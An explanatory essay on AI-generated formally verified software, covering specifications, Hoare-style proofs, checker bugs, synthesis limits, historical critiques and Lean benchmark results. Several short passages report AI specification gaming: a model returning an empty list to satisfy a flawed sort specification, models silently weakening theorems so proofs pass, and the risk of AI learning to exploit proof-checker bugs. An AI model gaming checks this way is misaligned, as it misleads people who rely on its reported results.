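# Can AI write software without bugs? Code, proofs and tests generated from formal specifications

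## What it means for software to be free of bugs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s. For most of that time it was too slow for ordinary software, because experts had to write detailed proofs by hand. AI systems can now do much of that work. In slides from June, the project behind the Lean programming language reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a data compression library, in Lean (Lean, 2026). The AI also proved that compressing and then decompressing data, up to a stated size, gives back the original.

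Results like this one have encouraged the broader claim that advanced AI could produce large classes of software free of bugs by generating code from a precise specification and then proving or testing that the code meets it. The strength of this claim depends on what "free of bugs" means.

### Bugs and specifications

A bug is a departure from what a program should do. Research on reliable systems uses more precise terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service, and a fault as its cause. Most of what programmers call bugs are faults in this sense, mistaken lines of code that can have no effect for years until some input triggers them. According to the paper, a system can fail either because its service does not comply with its specification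 or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's intended function.

A program can be called bug-free only relative to a specification. In everyday programming the specification is informal, such as a paragraph in a manual, a customer's request, or an assumption in the programmer's head. A formal specification is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so whether a program meets it is a mathematical question. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* concludes that one never proves a program correct, only its "conformance to specification". Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness". A specification is itself a complicated formal text, as open to mistakes as the program, and a proof shows only that the two agree, which Smith called "relative consistency".

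A specification usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs for which the program must work, and the postcondition describes how the output must relate to the input. Sorting a list of numbers is the standard small example. A first attempt at the postcondition might be "the output is in increasing order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The postcondition therefore needs another clause: the output must be a permutation of the input, that is, a rearrangement of the same elements. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm in just this way, as a function f for which

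for every list l: f(l) is a permutation of l, and f(l) is in increasing order.

The definition of "permutation" must account for repeated elements. If it required only that the two lists contain the same numbers, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 and still meet the specification.

Small changes to the task make the specification longer. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses an exercise where a program must sort only the elements at every third position of a list. The postcondition now has three clauses: the output is a permutation of the input, the elements at every third position are in order, and all other elements stay where they were.

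Incomplete specifications of sorting also turn up in practice. *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 article on AI-written code, recommends property-based testing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and checking each output against a general property. Its sample property for a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in which an AI must write a program together with a machine-checked proof, contains a subtler case. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order, and required a number x to be in the result exactly when x was in the input and occurred once in the result. An empty result satisfies the second condition, even though the condition appears to force every number from the input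 into the result. No number is in an empty result or occurs in it once, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every x. A language model returned the empty list for every input, and the checker accepted its proof. The proof was valid, but the specification was not faithful. A faithful specification covers all the behaviour its author intended, and nothing contrary to it.

### Tests and proofs

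A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the output is right, such as a list of known answers. Each test covers only one input, and Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would need about seven months. But a 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, and the same processor would need far longer than the age of the universe to test them.

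Testing can sometimes show that a function has no bugs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has few possible inputs, trying them all amounts to a proof. If we can show that the inputs fall into classes whose members behave alike, one test per class is enough. The essay also defends testing as a good use of limited effort, since a little testing may find a real bug, while a little verification gains hardly anything.

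A proof treats the input as an unknown, as algebra does, and so covers every input that the precondition allows. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) set out rules for such proofs. The basic formula, P {Q} R, means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Loops are the difficult part because they can run any number of times. Hoare's rule for them uses an invariant, a statement that each pass through the loop keeps true. If the invariant holds at the start, it still holds at the end, however many passes there were.

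Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r = x and a quotient q = 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is

x = r + y × q.

Each pass subtracts y from the first term and adds y to the second, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y. This fact and the invariant together imply that q and r are the correct quotient and remainder. If y is 0, the loop never stops, but the theorem still holds because Hoare's formula describes only runs that finish. Showing that a program finishes requires a separate proof.

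How useful a proof is also depends on how much the specification requires. A no-crash property requires only that, on the inputs covered, the program never crashes, never fails an assertion (a check written into the code by the programmer) and never breaks memory safety, for example by writing outside the memory set aside for it. Functional correctness requires the program to do everything its full specification says. The sorting program that returns an empty list has the no-crash property but is useless. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, places such properties on a scale from "no division by 0" to full functional correctness, and cautions that people use "verified" for very different points on it. A proof of functional correctness generally establishes the no-crash property too. For example, the functional correctness proof of seL4, an operating-system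 kernel, also rules out buffer overflows.

### Proof assistants and the trusted base

Hoare found even the division proof "excessively tedious", and a proof about a real program has far more steps than a person can check reliably. People therefore write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). Its proof checker, often called the kernel, is a small program that checks a finished proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. If the checker is sound, a proof it accepts is valid even if an AI found it by guesswork or by reasoning that nobody can follow.

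A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean: the specification, the model of the machine, the checker and the stated assumptions. Some projects publish theirs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of assembly code, the start-up code, and hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts. It says these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than the checking, and advises anyone worried about the proof to focus on them.

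Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug in its kernel that allowed a malicious program to get a proof of "false" accepted. Any theorem follows from "false". One safeguard is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people. Lean has a number of these, including nanoda, which did not have the July bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda, which has since been fixed.

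A user can also enlarge the trusted base by choosing a convenient feature. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" of the theorem that Lean marked as checked. It relies on an option that lets Lean run compiled code and accept the result as true. When one text operation was used to extract a one-byte piece at an enormously high position, its logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. This contradiction can be used to prove anything. The kernel was not at fault, but the option had added the compiler to the trusted base. Users can see this by having Lean list a theorem's assumptions.

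### Binary search

A short program that many people believed correct shows how a sound argument and a real bug can coexist. Binary search looks for a number, the key, in an array a of n numbers in increasing order, by halving the range again and again:

```
lo = 0
hi = n - 1
while lo <= hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2, without the fraction
    if a[mid] < key:       lo = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  hi = mid - 1
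    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

The invariant is that if the key is in the array, it lies between positions lo and hi, inclusive. At the start, that range is the whole array. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, everything before it is too, so moving lo past mid cannot exclude the key. Likewise, if a[mid] is larger, moving hi below mid cannot exclude the key. Each pass shortens the range by at least one position, so the loop must end, either at the key or with an empty range, which means the key is absent. The argument requires mid to lie between lo and hi, as the average of two integers always does.

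Unlike a mathematical integer, a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In Java a larger sum "overflows" and wraps round to a negative number, 2³² less than the true value. Suppose a binary search looks for a key near the end of an array of 1.5 billion numbers. On the first pass lo is 0, hi is 1,499,999,999 and mid is 749,999,999. The key is larger than the number there, so lo becomes 750,000,000. On the second pass lo + hi should be 2,249,999,999, but the computer stores −2,044,967,297. Halving that gives a midpoint of −1,022,483,648 instead of 1,124,999,999. The array has no negative positions, so a Java program stops with an error, while a C program reads memory outside the array, with unpredictable results.

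*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) brought the bug to wide attention. Joshua Bloch, then an engineer at Google, had written the binary search in Java's standard library, where the bug sat for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The same bug was in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known book by Jon Bentley, who had both proved the program correct and tested it. It went unnoticed there for two decades because it appears only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. Bloch's fix was to compute lo + (hi − lo) / 2, which gives the same midpoint without overflowing. His separate fix for C had to be corrected in 2008 because it still added two signed numbers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined when such a sum overflows.

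Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, quotes Bentley's remark that his proof was "still unfinished by some standards", with word overflow among the errors it had not excluded. Hoare's 1969 paper had already described three ways a computer might handle overflow, and a proof that depends on one of them must state it as an assumption. Someone trying to prove binary search correct for 32-bit integers would be unable to show that the sum in the midpoint calculation does not overflow. They could switch to Bloch's formula or add a precondition that the array has at most 2³⁰ elements. With that precondition in the specification, the original line has no bug.

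### Where a bug can survive

Bugs can remain where the code differs from its specification, where the mathematical model differs from the real machine, or where the specification differs from what people intended.

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but only for the code it covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post from April 2026, describes using an AI agent, Claude, to fuzz the AI-written version of zlib. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. More than 105 million runs turned up no memory faults in the Lean code, but they did expose a crash in the part that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorem. The program ran out of memory on a 156-byte file whose header gave the size of its contents as several exabytes.

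The same gap exists if the proof is about a copy of the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss AI systems that read code in an ordinary programming language and write their own version of it in Lean. That version may omit a way the original can fail, in which case the proof doesn't apply to the original. Tolmach and Klaus prefer translation by fixed rules, which engineers can check once and fix permanently. As an easier check, they suggest running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

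The proofs of binary search and the verified zlib missed bugs because their models of the computer differed from the real machine. The other zlib bug was in the Lean runtime, C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on and that the proofs assume is correct. To reserve memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the size requested. If that size was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped round to about 23, and the program then read far more data than the reserved space could hold. Like the binary search bug in Bloch's article twenty years earlier, this was an integer overflow. Better models can reduce the differences from the real machine but not eliminate them. For example, seL4's developers acknowledge that their proof does not apply if a cosmic ray changes the computer's memory.

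The gap between specification and intent is different, because intentions are not formal objects and no checker has access to them. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into factors A and B, with the specification A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. A specification that rules out 1 would still permit −1 and −14. Smith grants that attempting a proof often reveals such oversights, since it forces people to state their assumptions. He is less hopeful about oversights that concern the world outside the program. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States because its radar had detected the rising moon. Smith sees no reason to believe that a formal specification and a proof would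 have revealed the problem, because the designers' model of the world had left out the moon.

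## The argument for bug-free software from AI, and what mathematics allows

A proof can take years to find and seconds to check. The expectation that AI could produce software without bugs rests on this difference. The argument has four premises:

1. Many useful programs have precise specifications, or could have them.
2. An AI can search for a program and for a proof of its correctness at the same time.
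3. A small proof checker rejects every wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.
4. The cost of expert labour was the main obstacle to formal verification, and AI removes it.

If all four are true, people can have verified software wherever they can state exactly what they want. The argument's proponents largely agree about the search, the checker and the cost, but disagree about where the specifications will come from and how much software will end up verified.

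### Four versions of the argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gave an early version of this argument in AI Prospects' *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, an essay from around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). He compares the search for code and proof to learning Go, because success has a precise criterion, which is whether the checker accepts the proof. An AI can therefore learn by trial and reward, and can backtrack without limit. A poor choice lengthens the search but puts no error into the product, and every program with an accepted proof becomes training data for a better model. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models' tendency to make things up. An invented proof step does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

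Kleppmann's main argument is that, for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. The proof of seL4, for example, took 23 lines for every line of code. Cheap proofs would be worth their cost for much more software. He also expects AI to increase the demand for proofs, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, argues from security. In one month of 2026, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use such models too, and one bug that defenders miss is enough for them. Galois concludes that proof is the only lasting defence for critical components.

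In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura (2026), gives the most specific requirements for the checker. He says that it should be a few thousand lines long, that programmers should rewrite it independently in several languages, and that the company selling the AI should not also supply the verification. In October he told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean already had two checkers that were themselves verified, with a third coming soon. Such precautions matter more when an AI writes the proofs, because an AI rewarded for each accepted proof could stumble on a bug like the ones Ramana Kumar found in July and learn to exploit it.

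An AI can also satisfy a perfect checker by proving a different theorem from the one intended. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an account by a verification researcher who uses these tools, warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The checker accepts the proof because the weaker theorem is true. Given premise 3, nobody needs to read the proof, but someone still has to read the theorem to make sure it hasn't been weakened.

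Drexler is the most optimistic of the four about specifications. Everyone wants a program not to crash, hang or let intruders tamper with its data, so he thinks such requirements take people almost no effort to specify. When an AI replaces an existing system, the specification can start from that system's behaviour. For new software, he imagines an AI that discusses the options with users, shows them simulations and turns their choices into formal text that no human has to read. Kleppmann expects specification to become the hard part of verification, but still far easier than writing proofs by hand. De Moura proposes a shortcut in which the specification is a program that is obviously correct but too slow to use. The AI then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same answer.

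Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* disputes premise 1. It argues that a large enough budget could produce a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, because people know what a compiler should do, but that no budget would guarantee a verified web browser, because nobody can formally define what a web browser is. Galois struggled to specify even the PDF document format during several years of work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Programs that open PDF files try to repair malformed ones, each in a slightly different way, and most files in a large collection are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Galois' final specification matched neither the behaviour of real PDF readers nor any agreed idea of correct behaviour. If proofs become cheap, the article predicts, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell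 us what to want." Galois elsewhere lists generating specifications among the tasks that AI can automate, but this still requires somebody to have a preference for the AI to formalise.

Drexler's universal requirements partly answer this. A PDF reader that never crashes or breaks memory safety is a well-defined goal, even if nobody can define precisely what a PDF is. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for no-crash properties of almost any program, and for the functional correctness of compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels. It is doubtful for the functional correctness of a browser or word processor.

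The conclusions also differ in strength. Drexler writes that formal methods can make AI-generated code "absolutely trustworthy" if the specification is correct and the hardware works. Kleppmann says that software will not suddenly be bug-free. De Moura foresees people rebuilding the foundations of modern software with proofs, layer by layer, from cryptography and core libraries to storage engines, parsers and compilers.

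### A proof in full

Hoare's program for division by repeated subtraction is small enough to show exactly what a checker does and what it leaves to the author of the proof:

```
q = 0
r = x
while r >= y:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, the remainder r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while the quotient q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. A complete specification for whole numbers is

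precondition: x ≥ 0 and y > 0

postcondition: x = y × q + r and 0 ≤ r < y.

The invariant adds a second condition to Hoare's equation:

x = y × q + r and r ≥ 0.

The proof needs one rule about assignments. A statement is true after the line r = r − y exactly when the same statement, with every r replaced by r − y, is true before it. For example, r ≥ 0 holds after the line exactly when r − y ≥ 0 holds before it. With this rule, the proof consists of four checks.

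1. The invariant holds when the loop starts. Replacing q with 0 and r with x gives x = y × 0 + x and x ≥ 0. The equation is true by arithmetic, and the precondition supplies x ≥ 0.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Suppose it holds and r ≥ y, since otherwise the loop would have stopped. Working backwards through the two lines, replace q with q + 1 and then r with r − y. The result is x = y × (q + 1) + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0. Multiplying out the equation gives x = y × q + y + r − y, in which the two single y's cancel to leave the equation we assumed. The inequality is just r ≥ y.
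3. The invariant gives the postcondition when the loop stops. The loop stops only if r < y. Adding this to the invariant yields the postcondition exactly.
4. The loop does stop. Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and r never falls below 0. There can be at most x passes.

Every step is a substitution or a line of school algebra. Hoare published the first three checks as a twelve-line formal proof. Each line comes with the axiom, lemma or earlier lines that justify it, so a machine needs only to compare the line with its justification. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* is a modern version for Why3, a verification tool. It adds the requirement that the divisor be positive and a note that r is the quantity that must shrink. Why3 can work out the checks from these annotations.

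The rules do not specify which invariant to use. The postcondition itself, an obvious guess, fails the first check because for 17 and 5, r starts at 17, which is not less than 5. The statement r ≥ 0 alone passes the first two checks but is too weak, because it implies nothing about q.

Faster programs tend to need less obvious invariants. The program above takes 333,333,333 passes to divide a billion by 3. The following one takes 58, by doubling the divisor until it exceeds x and then halving it back:

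```
b = y
while b <= x:
    b = 2 * b
q = 0
r = x
while b > y:
    b = b / 2
    q = 2 * q
    if r >= b:
        r = r - b
        q = q + 1
```

The specification is unchanged, but the invariant for the second loop is now x = b × q + r and 0 ≤ r < b, where b is y times a power of two. Because b does not appear in the specification, someone has to see that halving b and doubling q leaves their product unchanged. After that, the checks are as easy as before. When the loop stops, b equals y, and the invariant becomes the postcondition. The slow program could also serve as the specification of the fast one, as de Moura suggests.

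AI has begun to find invariants for harder cases. De Moura reports on Veil, a tool that researchers at the National University of Singapore built on Lean to verify protocols, the rules that several computers follow to coordinate. For simpler protocols, the AI agent Claude Code can find most of the invariants within minutes.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

A common objection is that mathematicians proved long ago that nobody can verify software in general. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". If we run D on its own text, it does the opposite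 of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and therefore cannot exist.

Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have. For example, given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts its own input. Q is a correct sorting program exactly if P stops on x. A method that could always tell whether a program sorts correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

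Both theorems concern a method that must give the right answer about every program. An AI that writes its own programs does not need such a method. There are infinitely many sorting programs whose correctness it could never establish, but it needs only one that it can prove correct and can discard the rest. AI Prospects notes in a footnote that people use formal methods to develop code and proofs together, not to prove theorems about arbitrary code. A participant in the online discussion *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* answers the halting objection similarly, saying that engineers can design systems so that verification is possible. Turing himself saw no conflict, and McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits him and John von Neumann with early correctness proofs of small programs.

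A programmer who cannot prove that a loop stops can change the program, for example by giving the loop a fixed budget of steps. The AI did something similar for the Lean version of zlib. In February its theorem covered only data smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes), and de Moura attributes this limit to a step budget that the AI had used in the proof. He expected a human engineer to remove the limit. By June, according to Lean, the theorem held for data up to whatever maximum size the user sets.

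Discarding every program that can't be proved correct means discarding some correct ones. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that a machine can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose the system can neither prove nor refute a statement S, and a specification requires a program that prints 1 if S is true and 0 if S is false. Either a program that always prints 1 or one that always prints 0 is correct, but no proof in the system can show which. Customers rarely need software like this. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* notes that these limits rule out automatic proof for all statements but still leave an enormous amount of software that people can verify.

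### Finding a program from its specification

More relevant limits apply to synthesis, the task of constructing a program from a specification. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits that receive an endless stream of inputs and must respond to each as it arrives. Computer scientists call these reactive systems, and examples include network protocols and machine controllers. A solution to Church's problem is an algorithm that takes any specification in a given logic and either builds a system that meets it or reports that no such system exists.

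Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared connection. The specification requires that the arbiter never grant access to both clients at once and that it eventually grant every request. The simplest solution ignores the requests and gives each client access in turn. This meets the specification, although a designer may have wanted the arbiter to grant access only when a client requests it.

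Synthesis is equivalent to a game in which the environment chooses the inputs to try to expose an error, and the system chooses the outputs to try to satisfy the specification. A strategy with which the system always wins is a correct program. Julius Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber used this idea in 1969 to solve Church's problem, with an algorithm that determines which player can win and produces the winning strategy. The system can lose even if the specification contains no contradiction. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) gives the example of a specification that requires an output to depend on an input that has not yet arrived.

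In the worst case, the running time of Büchi and Landweber's algorithm can exceed 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and every taller tower of powers of a fixed height, where n is the length of the specification. Amir Pnueli had introduced a more manageable language, temporal logic, in 1977, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave an algorithm for synthesis from temporal logic whose worst-case running time is doubly exponential, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That is about 4 billion for n = 5, and a number with 309 digits for n = 10. Pnueli traces one exponential to turning the formula into an automaton that may guess, and the other to turning this into an automaton that never guesses. Rosner showed in 1990 that no algorithm can avoid the double exponential in every case, as Vardi recounts in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*. According to *A multi-paradigm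 language for reactive synthesis* (2016), this result discouraged people from developing synthesis tools.

Distributed systems are harder still, because each process sees only some of the inputs and a designer must work out how it will get the information it needs. Pnueli and Rosner proved that synthesis for such systems is undecidable, even with two independent processes. Their specification makes both processes write out the steps of an arbitrary computation. Since neither can see what the other has to do, they can agree in every case only by reproducing the computation correctly. An algorithm for distributed synthesis would therefore solve the halting problem. Here the generator cannot avoid the problem by choosing which program to write, because the difficulty lies in the specification.

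These theorems rule out only an algorithm that succeeds on every specification and recognises the impossible ones. They apply to human programmers as much as to AI, yet people write distributed systems without a general method. De Moura reports that Veil's developers proved, for any number of computers, two key properties of Rabia, a protocol that computers use to agree on a common decision. They also found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia that two other tools had missed.

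Vardi replies to those who call synthesis impractical that its doubly exponential running time is also a worst case. *Synthesis of Trigger Properties* explains part of this running time. Rosner found temporal specifications that only programs of at least doubly exponential size can meet, and any method needs a very long time just to write such a program down. Checking a finished program looks much faster than synthesis partly because researchers measure checking time against the length of the program as well as the specification. If a short program can meet the specification, this reason for the long running time no longer applies.

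Newer methods take advantage of this. Bounded synthesis searches only for small programs and, as *Reactive Synthesis* describes, avoids translating the formula into a deterministic automaton, one whose current state and input determine its next state. Other tools accept only a restricted form of temporal logic that is easier to handle. Finkbeiner cites results on two real designs: an arbiter for AMBA AHB, an industrial standard for communication within a chip, and a driver for an Intel network controller. A 2014 competition compared synthesis tools on about 500 benchmark problems.

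Worst-case theory can't predict whether a generator will succeed on typical software. Only experiments can show how often it finds a program and a proof, though the theory does rule out a guarantee that it always will. When a generator fails, its users may be unable to tell whether the specification is impossible to meet or the search was too short.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Critics have also asked whether a program proof should convince anyone. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, put it in their own words, generalised it and used it elsewhere, not through formal logic. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood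 found a fatal flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought program proofs would never get such scrutiny, because they are long, shallow and dull, and nobody would read them. Anyone who accepted one would have to do so on faith.

They pictured a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the program was formally correct, but not how reliable or safe it was or what would happen beyond its limits. Belief in the proof might lead people to remove safeguards, so that any failure would be massive, as on the Titanic. They thought this danger remote because they believed the message would never appear for a program of realistic size.

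Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied that year, later wrote in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions. He objected most to its framing of the choice as one between sensible engineering without verification and the hopes of verification's most naive supporters. In his 1989 article *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise considered the problem of unread proofs less serious than the critics did. He argued that programmers can write code with verification in mind, that proofs about programs seldom need much ingenuity, and that automatic checking could help weed out faulty proofs.

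Machine checking has since answered the part of the objection about mistakes in proofs. A checker applies the same standard to line 20,000 as to line 1. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq. It is about 60,000 lines long, but nobody needs to read it all to rule out an error like Kempe's. People can concentrate on the checker, which all the proofs in a system share, and on the statement of the theorem. Both are short enough to discuss, criticise and correct in the way De Millo and colleagues admired. The proofs of seL4 and the C compiler CompCert showed that the prediction about realistic programs was also wrong.

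AI also weakens their argument about changing software. They saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a program that differed by even one line, and doubted that anyone would keep verifying software that kept changing. An AI can be given this work even if no one would enjoy it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an AI that extended an existing proof about a compiler to a more complex source language, though "not without frustration and limitations".

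The critics' points about specifications have lasted better. The critics too pointed to the informal step from what people want to a formal specification, and added that real specifications can be huge and change daily. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, with more than 3,000 rates of pay, and an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up over half the code of real production systems. Their warning about "VERIFIED" may have become more relevant. Kleppmann looks forward to a time when nobody bothers to look at AI-generated code, just as few people now look at the machine code a compiler produces. People would then read only the theorem and its assumptions.

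### Proofs about physical machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection. His article *Program verification* distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in a machine. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, but only experience can show what a physical machine will do. Fetzer therefore concludes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

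Ten researchers responded in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, which called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They mainly complained that Fetzer had attacked a position nobody held, because the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had made such claims. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is never conclusive. The journal's editor defended publication, noting that the article had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision.

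Hoare's 1969 paper gives some support to both sides. Hoare opens by calling programming an exact science, in which pure deduction can in principle reveal all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment". But he says that even if the program, the compiler and the hardware were all proved correct, confidence would still depend on "the reliability of the electronics". When Barwise quoted the opening, he left out the words about the environment, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point this out.

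In *Fetzer*, Peter Ladkin (2019) gives a short counterexample to the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is true of everything, any program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This defeats the literal claim but not Fetzer's concern about guarantees, since such a specification guarantees nothing.

Barwise gives a better answer by treating program verification as applied mathematics. An engineer's theorem about a bridge is also about a model, and it predicts the bridge's behavior only as well as the model fits the bridge. This is not taken as a reason for engineers to stop calculating. Barwise considers the models used for computers better than most, because people built the machines and know how they work. He thinks both sides sometimes confuse a model with the thing it represents. On this view, Fetzer is right that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will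 do, but he should not infer from this that program proofs achieve little.

Neither AI nor machine checking changes this, and a careful version of the argument for bug-free software does not need them to. AI Prospects accepts that formal methods can cover hardware only down to its elementary parts, such as logic gates and memory cells. Physical faults can still occur below that level. Charge can leak from a memory cell, and in a RowHammer attack, a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Someone must also check that the factory built the chip as designed.

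Barwise observes that many bugs in released programs come from situations or uses that the designers failed to anticipate, rather than from programming errors. To prove that an air traffic control system does its job, one would need a reliable model of its surroundings and of the people who operate it, including what they believe about the program and how quickly they can use a mouse. He considers such a model much harder to build than a model of the computer or the solar system.

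## Experiments in which AI writes code and proof from a given specification

Controlled experiments can test whether an AI can write a program together with its proof, a task researchers call verified code generation. People write the specification in advance, the AI writes the code and the proof, and a proof checker checks whether the proof is valid. Most coding benchmarks instead score a program by running it on tests.

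### From single functions to whole repositories

The early benchmarks consisted of single-function tasks. VERINA, from May 2025, has 189 small programming problems in Lean. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of them on the first attempt but found a valid proof for only 3.6%. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, from September 2025, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have to write more of the proof themselves in Lean, because Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the routine reasoning.

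Larger verified programs are harder to write because their proofs depend on one another. A proof about one function may use lemmas, or helper theorems, about functions in other files, and a change to the code in one file can break proofs in several others. Some later benchmarks, such as VeruSAGE-Bench and VeriSoftBench, took their proof tasks from whole projects but supplied the finished code.

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write code and proofs together. Their benchmark, released in August, consists of 43 Lean repositories that they translated from existing software. Thirty come from Python projects, including libraries for RSA encryption, internet addresses and sorted lists. The other 13 come from projects in the verification languages Dafny, Verus and Rocq. The original code ranges from a few hundred lines to more than 50,000.

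Each repository fixes the data types, the interfaces (the names and types of the functions that the agent must write) and the specifications. There are 743 interfaces and 2,705 specifications in all. A small banking example has this specification:

for every account a and ledger L: if a does not exist in L, then creating a in L gives it a balance of 0.

The agent writes the functions that create accounts and look up balances, then proves this statement about them. Agents had 90 minutes for each repository and could edit files, run Lean and read its error messages. A repository counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification. Ye and colleagues chose this strict measure because code with an unproved specification can still have a bug, and because easy specifications can inflate a partial score. In a separate mode, they supplied working code and asked only for the proofs.

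| Model | Solved, agent's own code | Specifications passed | Solved, code supplied | Specifications passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 of 43 | 87.3% | 25 of 43 | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 of 43 | 65.0% | 6 of 43 | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 59.5% | 10 of 43 | 72.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 47.0% | 2 of 43 | 45.7% |

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, made more difference than which company made the model. GPT-5.5 solved 27 repositories at its highest setting, compared with 2 at its default. The highest setting cost about three times as much to run, or about $106 per solved repository. Claude Opus 4.8 was slower to start. It typically wrote most of its proof text in the last half hour and was still writing when time ran out, so a longer limit would probably have raised its score.

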